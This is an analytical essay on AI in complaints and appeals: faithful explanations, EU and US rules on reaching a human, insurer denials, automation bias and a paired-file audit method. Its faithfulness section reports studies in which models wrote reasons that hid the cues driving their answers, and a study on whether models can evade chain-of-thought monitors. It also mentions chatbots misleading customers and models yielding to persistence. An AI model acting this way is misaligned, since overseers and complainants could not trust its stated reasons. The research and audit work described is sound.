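Reasons might also improve the decision. The Supreme Court of Canada observed that officials can notice gaps in their reasoning when they draft carefully, and something similar can happen with models. In Lee's experiments, a small model corrected more of its mistakes when it had more room to write before its final answer. In experiments by Pawar and colleagues, rating each argument first helped models pick the winner of insurance disputes.

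These benefits require the reasoning to come before the decision. An agency may well make fewer mistakes if a model works through the payslip, the wage rule and the records before anyone sets the debt. Asking for reasons after the debt is set produces only a letter explaining it. The letter could be identical in both cases, so an auditor would need the system's records to see whether the reasoning or the decision came first.

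### Whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

A model's written reasoning may not explain its answer, even when the model writes the reasoning first. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) distinguish a faithful explanation, which shows how a system reached its output, from one that is only plausible. One of their examples is INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model classifies cases by whether they have a basis in law and then gives specific reasons for the classification. A litigant could find those reasons sensible without learning what produced the classification.

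Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions, and added a cue that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, and the models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers. Of the 426 such explanations the researchers checked, only one mentioned the cue.

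Those models are now very old, and later ones learned to reason at length before answering, which has helped only partly. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint added to a question changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate candour.

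Tests that plant hints may exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used ordinary questions without hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two and asked again. They looked for question pairs where a model systematically gave the same yes-or-no answer to both versions and justified each one. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on 0.04% when it reasoned first.

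Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another reason for some optimism in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain much of the real work, and the model has difficulty hiding what it is doing.

A complicated overpayment over several months may be such a task. Moving one payment from March to April is probably too easy, so a model could reach $1,840 for some other reason and then explain it by the wage rule. Pattison and colleagues' study of blind refusal supports this, since models that discussed a person's reason were hardly more likely to help.

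The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own choices with plausible theories rather than knowledge of what caused them, so an official's letter, like a model's, is not a faithful record of how the decision was made. But a specific letter from an official was useful evidence that the official had at least read the file. A model can write about every page of the file, and the reader still cannot tell whether a payslip in it affected the decision. However, an auditor can test a model by giving it the same case again with one date changed, which would not work with an official who remembers the case.

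### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives some people a right to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works, and held that the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision.

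The court also said that a company cannot satisfy the duty to explain by handing over a complicated formula. It has to describe, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, so a plausible story about the decision would not meet the standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

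The restriction to fully automated decisions leaves out many grievance systems, since courts and agencies mostly use AI to assist human decision-makers. But an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an agency whose officials nearly always accept a model's recommendation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more AI-assisted decisions. If a decision based on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk significantly affects someone, that person is entitled to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, which would plausibly include a model that recommended the woman's debt. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory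 tasks, so this right might not apply if a tool only summarised her letter or drafted the reply. A summary that left out the payslip could still decide her case, just as a recommendation could.

The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the timetable in force. (Rights to have a person review the decision are a separate matter.)

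Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that neither law settles how specific an explanation must be, or how faithful to the system's inner workings. They contrast INACIA's case-by-case reasons with ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcome of a case but offers only a general description of how it works. A general description of how the agency's model processes wages would be of little use to the woman. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would help her much more, because if the agency had to tell her that a payment date in April would have cut the debt to $310, she could point to the payslip she had already sent.

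## Who can change the outcome

Even if the woman's payslip is decisive, it can't reduce her $1,840 debt unless it reaches a person or program with the power to change the debt. The agency will have decided whether the payslip can reach such a person or program when it set up the software, before she wrote.

### Limits, records and handoffs

An organisation can cap what its chat agent gives away. Suppose a shop lets the agent refund up to $50. During the conversation, the agent can refund a customer for a $45 kettle that overheats, but not for a faulty $400 oven, however good the evidence. The cap is reasonable because language models sometimes give in to people who merely persist, and it limits how much the shop loses when they do. But if the agent has nowhere to send larger claims, the cap in effect refuses them without the customer being told.

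Access to records matters as much as money. An agent that cannot see when the employer paid the woman can only repeat what she tells it. The agency could let it read payment records but not change debts. The agent could then confirm the date and send an official a correction to approve.

Escalation rules determine which conversations reach a person. If the software transfers people who mention a lawyer or sound furious, quieter people will stay with the chatbot. A fairer rule would transfer anyone who supplies evidence that would change the outcome if it were genuine. The woman's payslip would qualify, even if she wrote politely. The official would also need to receive the payslip itself, not just a summary.

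The person who takes over may be no more able to help than the chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot said that Moffatt could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, which the airline's policy did not allow. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still got no refund. When the case went to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

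### When giving up counts as success

Companies often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of contacts it closes without passing them to an employee. The rate is easy to measure and roughly follows the money saved on staff. But as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, it includes customers who give up after the third irrelevant reply as well as those who get an answer, because neither group reaches an employee.

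The following invented figures show what can happen to 1,000 complaints when a company makes the button for a human agent harder to find.

| What happens to the complaint | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solves it | 600 | 600 |
| A person solves it | 120 | 40 |
| It reaches a person, who doesn't solve it | 30 | 10 |
| The customer gives up on the chatbot | 250 | 350 |
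| **Containment rate** | **85%** | **95%** |
| **Problems solved** | **72%** | **64%** |

The containment rate rises by ten points while 80 fewer people get their problem solved. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a manager who sees only the containment rate would have good reason to hide the button.

New York City has proposed rules that would make such failures easier to see. Brinsa reports that businesses would have to count, at least once a year, how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include someone who came back the next day with the same problem, but not someone who gave up or, presumably, someone who returned a week later.

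American regulators saw this problem before the current generation of chatbots. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders, described complaints from customers stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. It also warned that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is disputing a charge, which can give the bank legal duties that a general question doesn't.

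In its case for the rules, the city cites a 2023 survey by Gartner, a research firm. According to Brinsa, customers who had used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17%. Those figures are old, and current models would probably understand the disputes better. That may not help much if the difficulty is in acting on them. A return often follows a standard rule, while a billing dispute requires someone to check the account and give back money the company has already taken.

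### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In 2024, Nevada's employment department arranged for Google to build a system to help decide unemployment benefit appeals. Todd Feathers described the plan in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024). A language model would read the transcript of an appeal hearing, recommend whether the person should receive benefits and draft the decision. The department promised that a human referee would review every draft before a decision went out.

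The referee would therefore have full power to change the outcome. Whether the referee would use it depends partly on time, because the department wanted the system to cut hours of writing to minutes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save that much time only if the review was very cursory. This may be slightly overstated, since writing a decision takes time even when the referee already knows what to decide. But a referee who checks every finding in the draft against the transcript will lose much of the time saved.

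A mistake that gets past the referee may also be hard to correct. Another lawyer at the organisation said that a court reviewing the decision generally cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. If a draft put the woman's wages in March and the referee signed it, a judge might have to accept the date as long as some evidence supported it.

One advantage of Nevada's design is that a referee who has conducted the hearing has heard the claimant's arguments before seeing the draft. The most informative statistic would be how often referees change the recommended outcome, and why.

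### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Doctors and hospitals can either ask for approval before treatment or face a review before Medicare pays them.

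Under the pilot's rules, only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails the test. That clinician works for a company that receives a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for a treatment. Medicare adjusts the company's payments for the quality of its work, which should discourage careless refusals, but the company still has a financial interest in finding that the patient's doctor is wrong.

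The route for challenging a refusal also makes it hard to measure how often patients get one reversed. A doctor can resubmit a rejected request with better evidence as many times as necessary, but Medicare's formal appeals process opens only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses to pay the bill. Counting formal appeals would therefore leave out patients whose doctors succeeded by resubmitting and those who never had the treatment.

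The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued for records about the pilot under the US freedom of information law. Records of rejections, resubmissions and clinicians' changes to the AI's findings would help show whether evidence from a patient's doctor makes any difference.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

The argument over AI and insurance began with Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action filed in 2023, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short stays in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. The algorithm estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with past patients. UnitedHealth says that it uses the estimate only as a guide and that clinicians decide on coverage under Medicare's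 rules.

A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let the patients sue for breach of contract. Their insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the court could consider whether people had made them. The judge also excused the patients from first completing Medicare's lengthy appeals process. Patients have brought a similar suit against Humana, another large insurer.

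Clinicians can have formal authority over a decision and still have little freedom to use it. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the algorithm had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length it predicted. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Employees who met such a target could hardly let a patient's circumstances affect the length of the stay, however carefully they listened.

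A Senate investigation, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its reviews. The company was changing other procedures too, so this does not prove that automation caused the rise.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

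### What a reversal rate proves

In the KFF figures, insurers overturned about four in five of the denials that people appealed, but that rate can't be applied to all denials because the people who appeal are not typical. They are more likely to have a strong case, a determined doctor or a relative with time for the paperwork. Of every 1,000 denials, people appealed about 115, and insurers overturned about 93 of those. Nobody reconsidered the other 885, so the share of all denials that were mistaken could be anywhere from about 9%, if those 885 were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

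To narrow that range, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did something close to this in 2022, using a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much lower than the success rate on appeal, but if that rate held for 2024, it would still mean hundreds of thousands of wrong denials that year.

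A reversal also does not show why the decision changed. An insurer may overturn a denial because the doctor's argument persuaded a reviewer, because the doctor sent a missing scan, or because arguing would cost more than paying. The shop with the automatic $30 refund has a reversal rate of 100%. If the benefits agency cancelled the woman's debt to clear a backlog, her appeal would count as successful even though nobody looked at her payslip.

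A low reversal rate is also ambiguous. It may mean that the first decisions were good, or that the people who hear appeals uphold whatever decision they review. Any rate above zero shows that reversal is possible, and a large office that never reversed a decision would need to explain why.

A high reversal rate may even suit the organisation, since an insurer that gives way on most appeals loses little if almost nobody appeals. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of the disputed denials are reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. KFF reports a much higher appeal rate, but it counts appeals as a share of denials. On either figure, most people who are refused don't appeal, so the insurer's first decision stands.

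### Appeals against account bans

People who lose a social media account often suspect that one machine banned them and another rejected their appeal. In July 2025, the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored the accounts after the BBC asked its press office about them. More than 27,000 people had signed a petition that blamed AI moderation for false bans and called the appeals process unfit for purpose. The restored accounts show that somebody could change the outcome, but the users' appeals apparently had not reached that person or had not persuaded them.

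The speed of a reply is often the only evidence users have of whether a person reviewed their appeal. Ars Technica's *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials* (2025) describes a creator who lost videos about installing Windows 11 and whose appeals were answered so quickly that he doubted a person had watched the videos. YouTube restored them and said that no problem with automation had caused either the removals or the rejected appeals. The creator and YouTube could both be right, because a person can reject an appeal in a minute without watching the video, and YouTube's denial leaves open how much of the work was automated.

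In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, it would hardly matter whether a person or a program handled those appeals, because neither would have received the user's argument.

European users can also take a dispute to an independent body, though its decisions do not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platforms. Many of these were default decisions, which it issued because the platform had not sent it the disputed content. The user wins these cases without anyone judging whether the platform was right, which is another reason to interpret reversal rates carefully.

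### Rights to reach a person

Lawmakers have responded with rights to human help. The table compares four rules, of which New York City's is still a proposal.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Customers of private businesses with annual revenue above $500 million | A human agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| New York City's proposed rules | Customers of businesses that use automated customer service in the city | A route to a person, or an alternative such as a callback |
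| Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People subject to certain fully automated decisions with serious effects | Human intervention, and the right to give their view and contest the decision |
| Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act | Users who complain about a platform's moderation decisions | A decision that qualified staff supervise and that is not purely automated |

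California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes the bill's author as saying that people deserve a human who can "understand their situation and help solve the problem". But the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), defines a customer service agent as any natural person who provides direct service or support for the business. The definition does not require that person to be able to approve a refund or see the customer's file.

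In June, before the bill passed, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators whether any live representative would be enough or only one who could resolve the issue. Read literally, the final definition allows any live representative. A company could therefore comply by connecting a customer within 15 minutes to someone who apologises but has no more power than the chatbot to resolve the issue.

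The duties are also fairly weak. A business only has to make a "good faith effort", which it can show by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. Customers cannot sue, and only a public prosecutor can seek the penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The 15-minute limit does not apply to email, web forms or voicemail. Legislators removed a requirement in an early version that companies run a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help from an agent. That process might have recorded some of the people who gave up.

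AB 1609 would not help the woman with the $1,840 debt, because it covers only private businesses. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care and payment, including prior authorisation.

CalChamber argued in April that time limits would rush human agents and cause mistakes. This concern is worth taking seriously, since an agent watching the clock may not open an attachment. The final law doesn't limit the length of a conversation, but companies are supposed to keep each wait after the connection under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour. An agent who needs to consult the billing department may still feel rushed.

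AB 578, an older and narrower California law, specifies the remedy itself. Since January 2026, it has required food delivery platforms to give full refunds to the original payment method, and to provide a human when automation cannot resolve the problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. Someone whose dinner never arrived is entitled to the refund whether a person or an AI answers the complaint. Lawmakers can set a remedy in advance when a complaint is common and simple, but they could not easily write such a rule for every disputed payslip.

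New York City's proposal covers old phone menus as well as AI. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it did not clearly tell customers at the start that they were not dealing with a human. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people quickly to a human when a chatbot cannot meet their request. Brinsa describes a looser requirement, under which a business that offered no way to reach a person would face a legal presumption against it, which it could try to rebut. If staff were unavailable or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer a contact form, a text line or a callback instead.

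The proposal covers bad answers as well as the lack of human staff. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that businesses would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information. Fines would run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third, and Brinsa adds that violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and a transition period would follow any final rule.

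Brinsa also notes a provision that would stop businesses from using their reliance on technology as a defence, the kind of argument Air Canada tried. But according to a summary on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the records businesses would have to keep would show whether a customer reached a person or just joined a queue, not whether that person then corrected the charge.

The GDPR comes closer to requiring uptake, because a person can ask for a human, put their side and contest the decision. In guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. Under that guidance, a sympathetic employee with no access to the woman's debt would not be enough. But the right applies only when the stakes are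 high enough, as *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* points out. It also generally applies only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had removed several drivers from its app after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a symbolic act, so it treated the decisions as automated.

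The Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain whether or not the first decision was automated. Article 20 also obliges a platform to reverse its decision when a complaint contains sufficient grounds. It requires complaints to be decided "under the supervision of" qualified staff, but that could plausibly describe an employee who oversees a system handling thousands of appeals and reads very few of them. The article may therefore not guarantee that a person will read a particular user's appeal.

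Two American states are regulating human review in other kinds of automated decisions. California's SB 947 concerns employers who discipline or dismiss workers. The governor signed it on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that an employer that relies primarily on an automated system must have a human "corroborate" the system's output. That word is unfortunate, because a reviewer can look for support for a conclusion without asking the worker what is wrong with it.

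Colorado requires "meaningful human review" for decisions under a law whose draft rules take effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply. The state has said only that it will focus first on egregious and intentional violations. The requirement's effect will depend largely on what the state's attorney general accepts as meaningful review.

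### Whether the reviewer reads the case

All these rights are based on the assumption that a person will consider an argument that a machine would miss. People who judged court procedures from the outside seem to share this assumption, since they rated a brief human review as fair as a human court. Evidence from real offices gives it less support.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system at the health insurer Cigna that flagged claims where a test did not match the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny anyone care. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, according to a company document.

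A Polish benefits program gave staff more freedom to overrule its algorithm, but they rarely did. From 2014, job centres used the algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks changed the result in 0.58% of cases. The algorithm might have been right nearly every time, so the low figure alone doesn't prove that clerks deferred to it. But they had little time for each person, and some worried about having to justify a change to a supervisor. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

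Experiments can test deference more directly, since the researchers know when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 46% with wrong ones.

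These radiologists had the image in front of them and were trying to read it correctly. An official who sees an AI recommendation of $1,840 and a summary that omits the payslip is much less likely to notice a mistake.

Officials who defer to an AI's recommendation may defer just as much to a colleague's note on the front of a file. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If so, replacing the AI's recommendation with a junior clerk's would do little to protect the complainant.

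In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to do the job such policies give them. He also warned that the policies can shift the blame for a faulty system's mistakes to the person who signs the decision. His conclusion about people's ability to do the job may be too pessimistic for appeals. A complainant who sends a payslip gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, which a radiologist looking at a mammogram does not get. None of these experiments included a person who argued against the recommendation in their own case.

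The reviewer would still need to see that reason, and have the time and freedom to act on it. An official could read the woman's letter and payslip and write down which month the wages belong in before opening the model's recommendation of $1,840. This would take longer than approving a draft, so the agency would lose some of the savings that led it to buy the software.

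## How to test a complaints system for uptake

An auditor with access to the benefits agency's system can submit the woman's file twice, with and without the payslip dated 2 April, and see whether the debt changes. That takes permission and some preparation. Scoring the agency's letters is much easier, but it cannot replace a test of the decision.

### Scoring the letters

The simplest text measure counts how many of the complainant's points a reply mentions. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) describes an AI system that helps researchers answer peer reviewers. The paper uses a fuller measure, in which an AI judge scores each reply from 0 to 5 on nine qualities, including whether the reply covers every major point, supports its claims with evidence and keeps a respectful tone.

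The longer letter restated all three of the woman's arguments and left the debt at $1,840. The curt letter mentioned only the wages, but it corrected the mistake and cut the debt to $310. Counting the points each letter mentions would therefore rank the longer one higher. Marking the evidence as well would lower the longer letter's score, because it gives no reason, but a drafting model could easily add one.

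In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a cleverer measure for school lessons, where good teachers build on what pupils say. They use "uptake" to mean roughly that the teacher shows they are following the pupil, which is closer to Austin's sense than to the four conditions. If a reply takes up a remark, they reason, it should be easy to tell which remark it answers. A reply like "Great answer!" shows little uptake by this measure because it could follow almost any remark.

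They collected 259,000 pairs of remarks and replies from maths lessons, online tutoring and telephone conversations. For each remark they also drew three random replies from the same source, and they trained a small language model called BERT to tell the real reply from the random ones. If f(t, s) is the model's estimate of the probability that t is the real reply to s, the score is:

> pJSD(t, s) = log 2 + ½ × [log f(t, s) + average of log(1 − f(t′, s))]

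Here t′ stands for the random replies, and pJSD is short for pointwise Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell the real reply from a random one. The score is 0 when the model can only guess and approaches 0.69 when it is certain and right. (The published formula has a minus sign before the ½. That must be a slip, because it would give the highest scores to the replies that fit worst.)

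Suppose the model, given the woman's letter, assigns random replies a 2% chance of being the real one. The warm form letter might get 50%, for a score of 0.34, and the letter that restates her arguments might get 98%, for a score of 0.67. These probabilities are invented, but the second letter would very likely score higher, since hardly any other complainant has a payslip dated 2 April, a call reference and a flat at risk. The curt correction would also score well because it mentions the wages of 2 April. The measure can therefore identify the form letter, but it can't distinguish a refusal that ignored the payslip from a correction that used it.

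The measure can still be useful to teachers. On 2,246 classroom exchanges, its scores correlated at 0.54 with expert ratings, slightly better than the 0.52 for counting how many of the pupil's words the teacher repeated. In 4,604 tutoring sessions, students were also slightly more satisfied when their tutors scored higher. A tutor's reply is a large part of the teaching, so a good reply is good evidence about the tutor. But a letter about a debt can be entirely separate from the decision about the debt, so a good letter may not show whether the person's arguments were considered in that decision.

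### Changing one thing in the file

The paired-file method tests the decision. For the benefits agency, it would work like this:

1. Collect closed cases in which the auditor knows the correct outcome and one argument settles it. In the woman's case, her employer has confirmed that most of the wages went out on 2 April.
2. Make four versions of each file. The decisive version contains the payslip. The stripped version leaves out the payslip and everything that refers to it. The placebo version replaces it with something of the same length and form, such as a payslip from the previous year and a paragraph on why it matters. The angry version is the stripped version in a furious tone, with no new facts.
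3. Ask someone who did not write the versions to check that nothing else has changed.
4. Run each version several times, in random order and in new sessions, so that the system carries nothing over from one run to the next.
5. Record whether the system reversed the original decision, what its summary of the case contained and what reply it wrote.

The auditor then calculates two differences:

> uptake effect = reversal rate in the decisive version − reversal rate in the placebo version
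>
> tone effect = reversal rate in the angry version − reversal rate in the stripped version

Only the decisive version should succeed, so an ideal system has an uptake effect of 100 percentage points and a tone effect of 0. The uptake effect is similar to the gap between how often right and wrong challenges to exam answers persuade a system, but here the good and bad arguments match in length and form. Without the placebo, a system that granted every appeal with a document attached would look very responsive to arguments. The placebo also has to be convincing, because presentation alone can affect an AI's judgment. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, raised AI peer reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 by changing only how papers presented the same evidence.

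Reversal rates test the second and third conditions of uptake by showing whether the system can tell a good payslip from a useless one and whether the good one can change the debt. The auditor can test the first condition by looking for the April date in the summaries. For the fourth, the auditor checks whether the reply tells the woman what happened to the payslip and whether that account matches the run. If the uptake effect is low, the auditor can also skip the summary and give the payslip directly to the person or model that decides. A sharp rise in reversals would mean that the summary had been failing to convey the argument.

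A system that looks up payment dates for itself could correct the debt in all four versions and so have an uptake effect of zero, even though it served the woman better than any other system. To avoid this misleading result, the auditor can alter the test records so that they support the original decision in every version except the decisive one, or use arguments that only the complainant could supply. Either way, the auditor should publish all four reversal rates and the differences between them.

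The test should also include everything the working system uses, such as any search for similar past cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested models on 65 borderline requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was given the request with three similar past cases. It refused the refund in all six tries when the records showed that those cases had been denied, and approved it in all six when only the recorded decisions were changed to approvals. Across the 65 requests, the same change raised approvals by 41.7 points. An auditor who left out the search, or let it return different cases for each version, could easily mistake its influence for the payslip's.

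The argument and the placebo should also appear in the same position, because Wu found that models playing jurors formed early impressions that were hard to shift. If a payslip is on page 1 of one version, the placebo should be on page 1 of the other.

### Two systems with the same survey score

In this invented example, an auditor tests two systems on 200 files, running four versions of each file five times, for 4,000 decisions per system. For each system, 70% of real complainants said in a survey that they felt heard.

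| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Complainants who felt heard | 70% | 70% |
| Reversals, decisive version | 82% | 31% |
| Reversals, placebo version | 6% | 22% |
| Reversals, stripped version | 4% | 9% |
| Reversals, angry version | 7% | 24% |
| **Uptake effect (95% confidence interval)** | **76 points (71 to 81)** | **9 points (3 to 15)** |
| **Tone effect (95% confidence interval)** | **3 points (0 to 6)** | **15 points (10 to 20)** |

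System A misses nearly a fifth of the decisive arguments but clearly distinguishes them from placebos. System B barely distinguishes the two, and there a complainant without a decisive argument gains 13 points by attaching a useless document and 15 by getting angry.

The live reversal rate might not reveal the difference either. Suppose one in five real appeals contains a decisive argument and the rest resemble the placebo version. System A would then reverse about 21% of decisions and System B about 24%, but about three-quarters of System A's reversals would be deserved, compared with about a quarter of System B's.

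To calculate the intervals, the auditor first finds the difference between the two reversal rates for each file, then takes the average difference across files and works out how much it varies:

> 95% confidence interval = average difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

Here n is the number of files and s is the standard deviation of the differences between files. The example assumes that s is 36 points for System A's uptake effect and 43 for System B's, and 22 and 36 for their tone effects. The formula uses the number of files because five runs of one file are not five independent cases. With 20 files and the same s, System B's interval would stretch from about −10 to 28 points, and the auditor could not say whether the decisive argument helped at all. Solving the formula for n gives the number of files needed for a chosen margin. For a margin of 5 points and an s of 43, the auditor needs about 284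 files.

### Published audits

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) ran a test close to this one on grade appeals, loan applications and emergency-room triage. They wrote nine cases with rules that fixed the right answer. In one, a lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672. One version adds a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and another adds an irrelevant passage of almost the same length, about a botanical garden for example. Another version raises the score to 700, which should turn the refusal into an approval. Eight models decided each version 20 times.

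The emotional accounts changed the approval rate by −0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4, which is very close to no tone effect. This result is compatible with the experiments in which a blunt remark persuaded models to change their answers, because those models were answering a user who pushed back. Here the models read a single file with explicit rules, and nobody argued with them afterwards.

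The models were less reliable when the evidence changed. They made the right change in 82.2% of runs, and in 97% to 100% for four of the loan and triage cases. In two of the three grade appeals, they did so only about half the time. Chun and Elkins attribute this to ambiguous rules about what counts as documentation. That explanation is fair but still worrying, because many complaints depend on whether a document proves what the complainant says it does, and a model that is excellent with credit scores could still mishandle payslips.

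With 20 runs of each version, a comparison within one case could reliably detect only shifts of about 44 points or more. Chun and Elkins got a much more precise overall figure by pooling thousands of responses, but those responses still came from nine cases.

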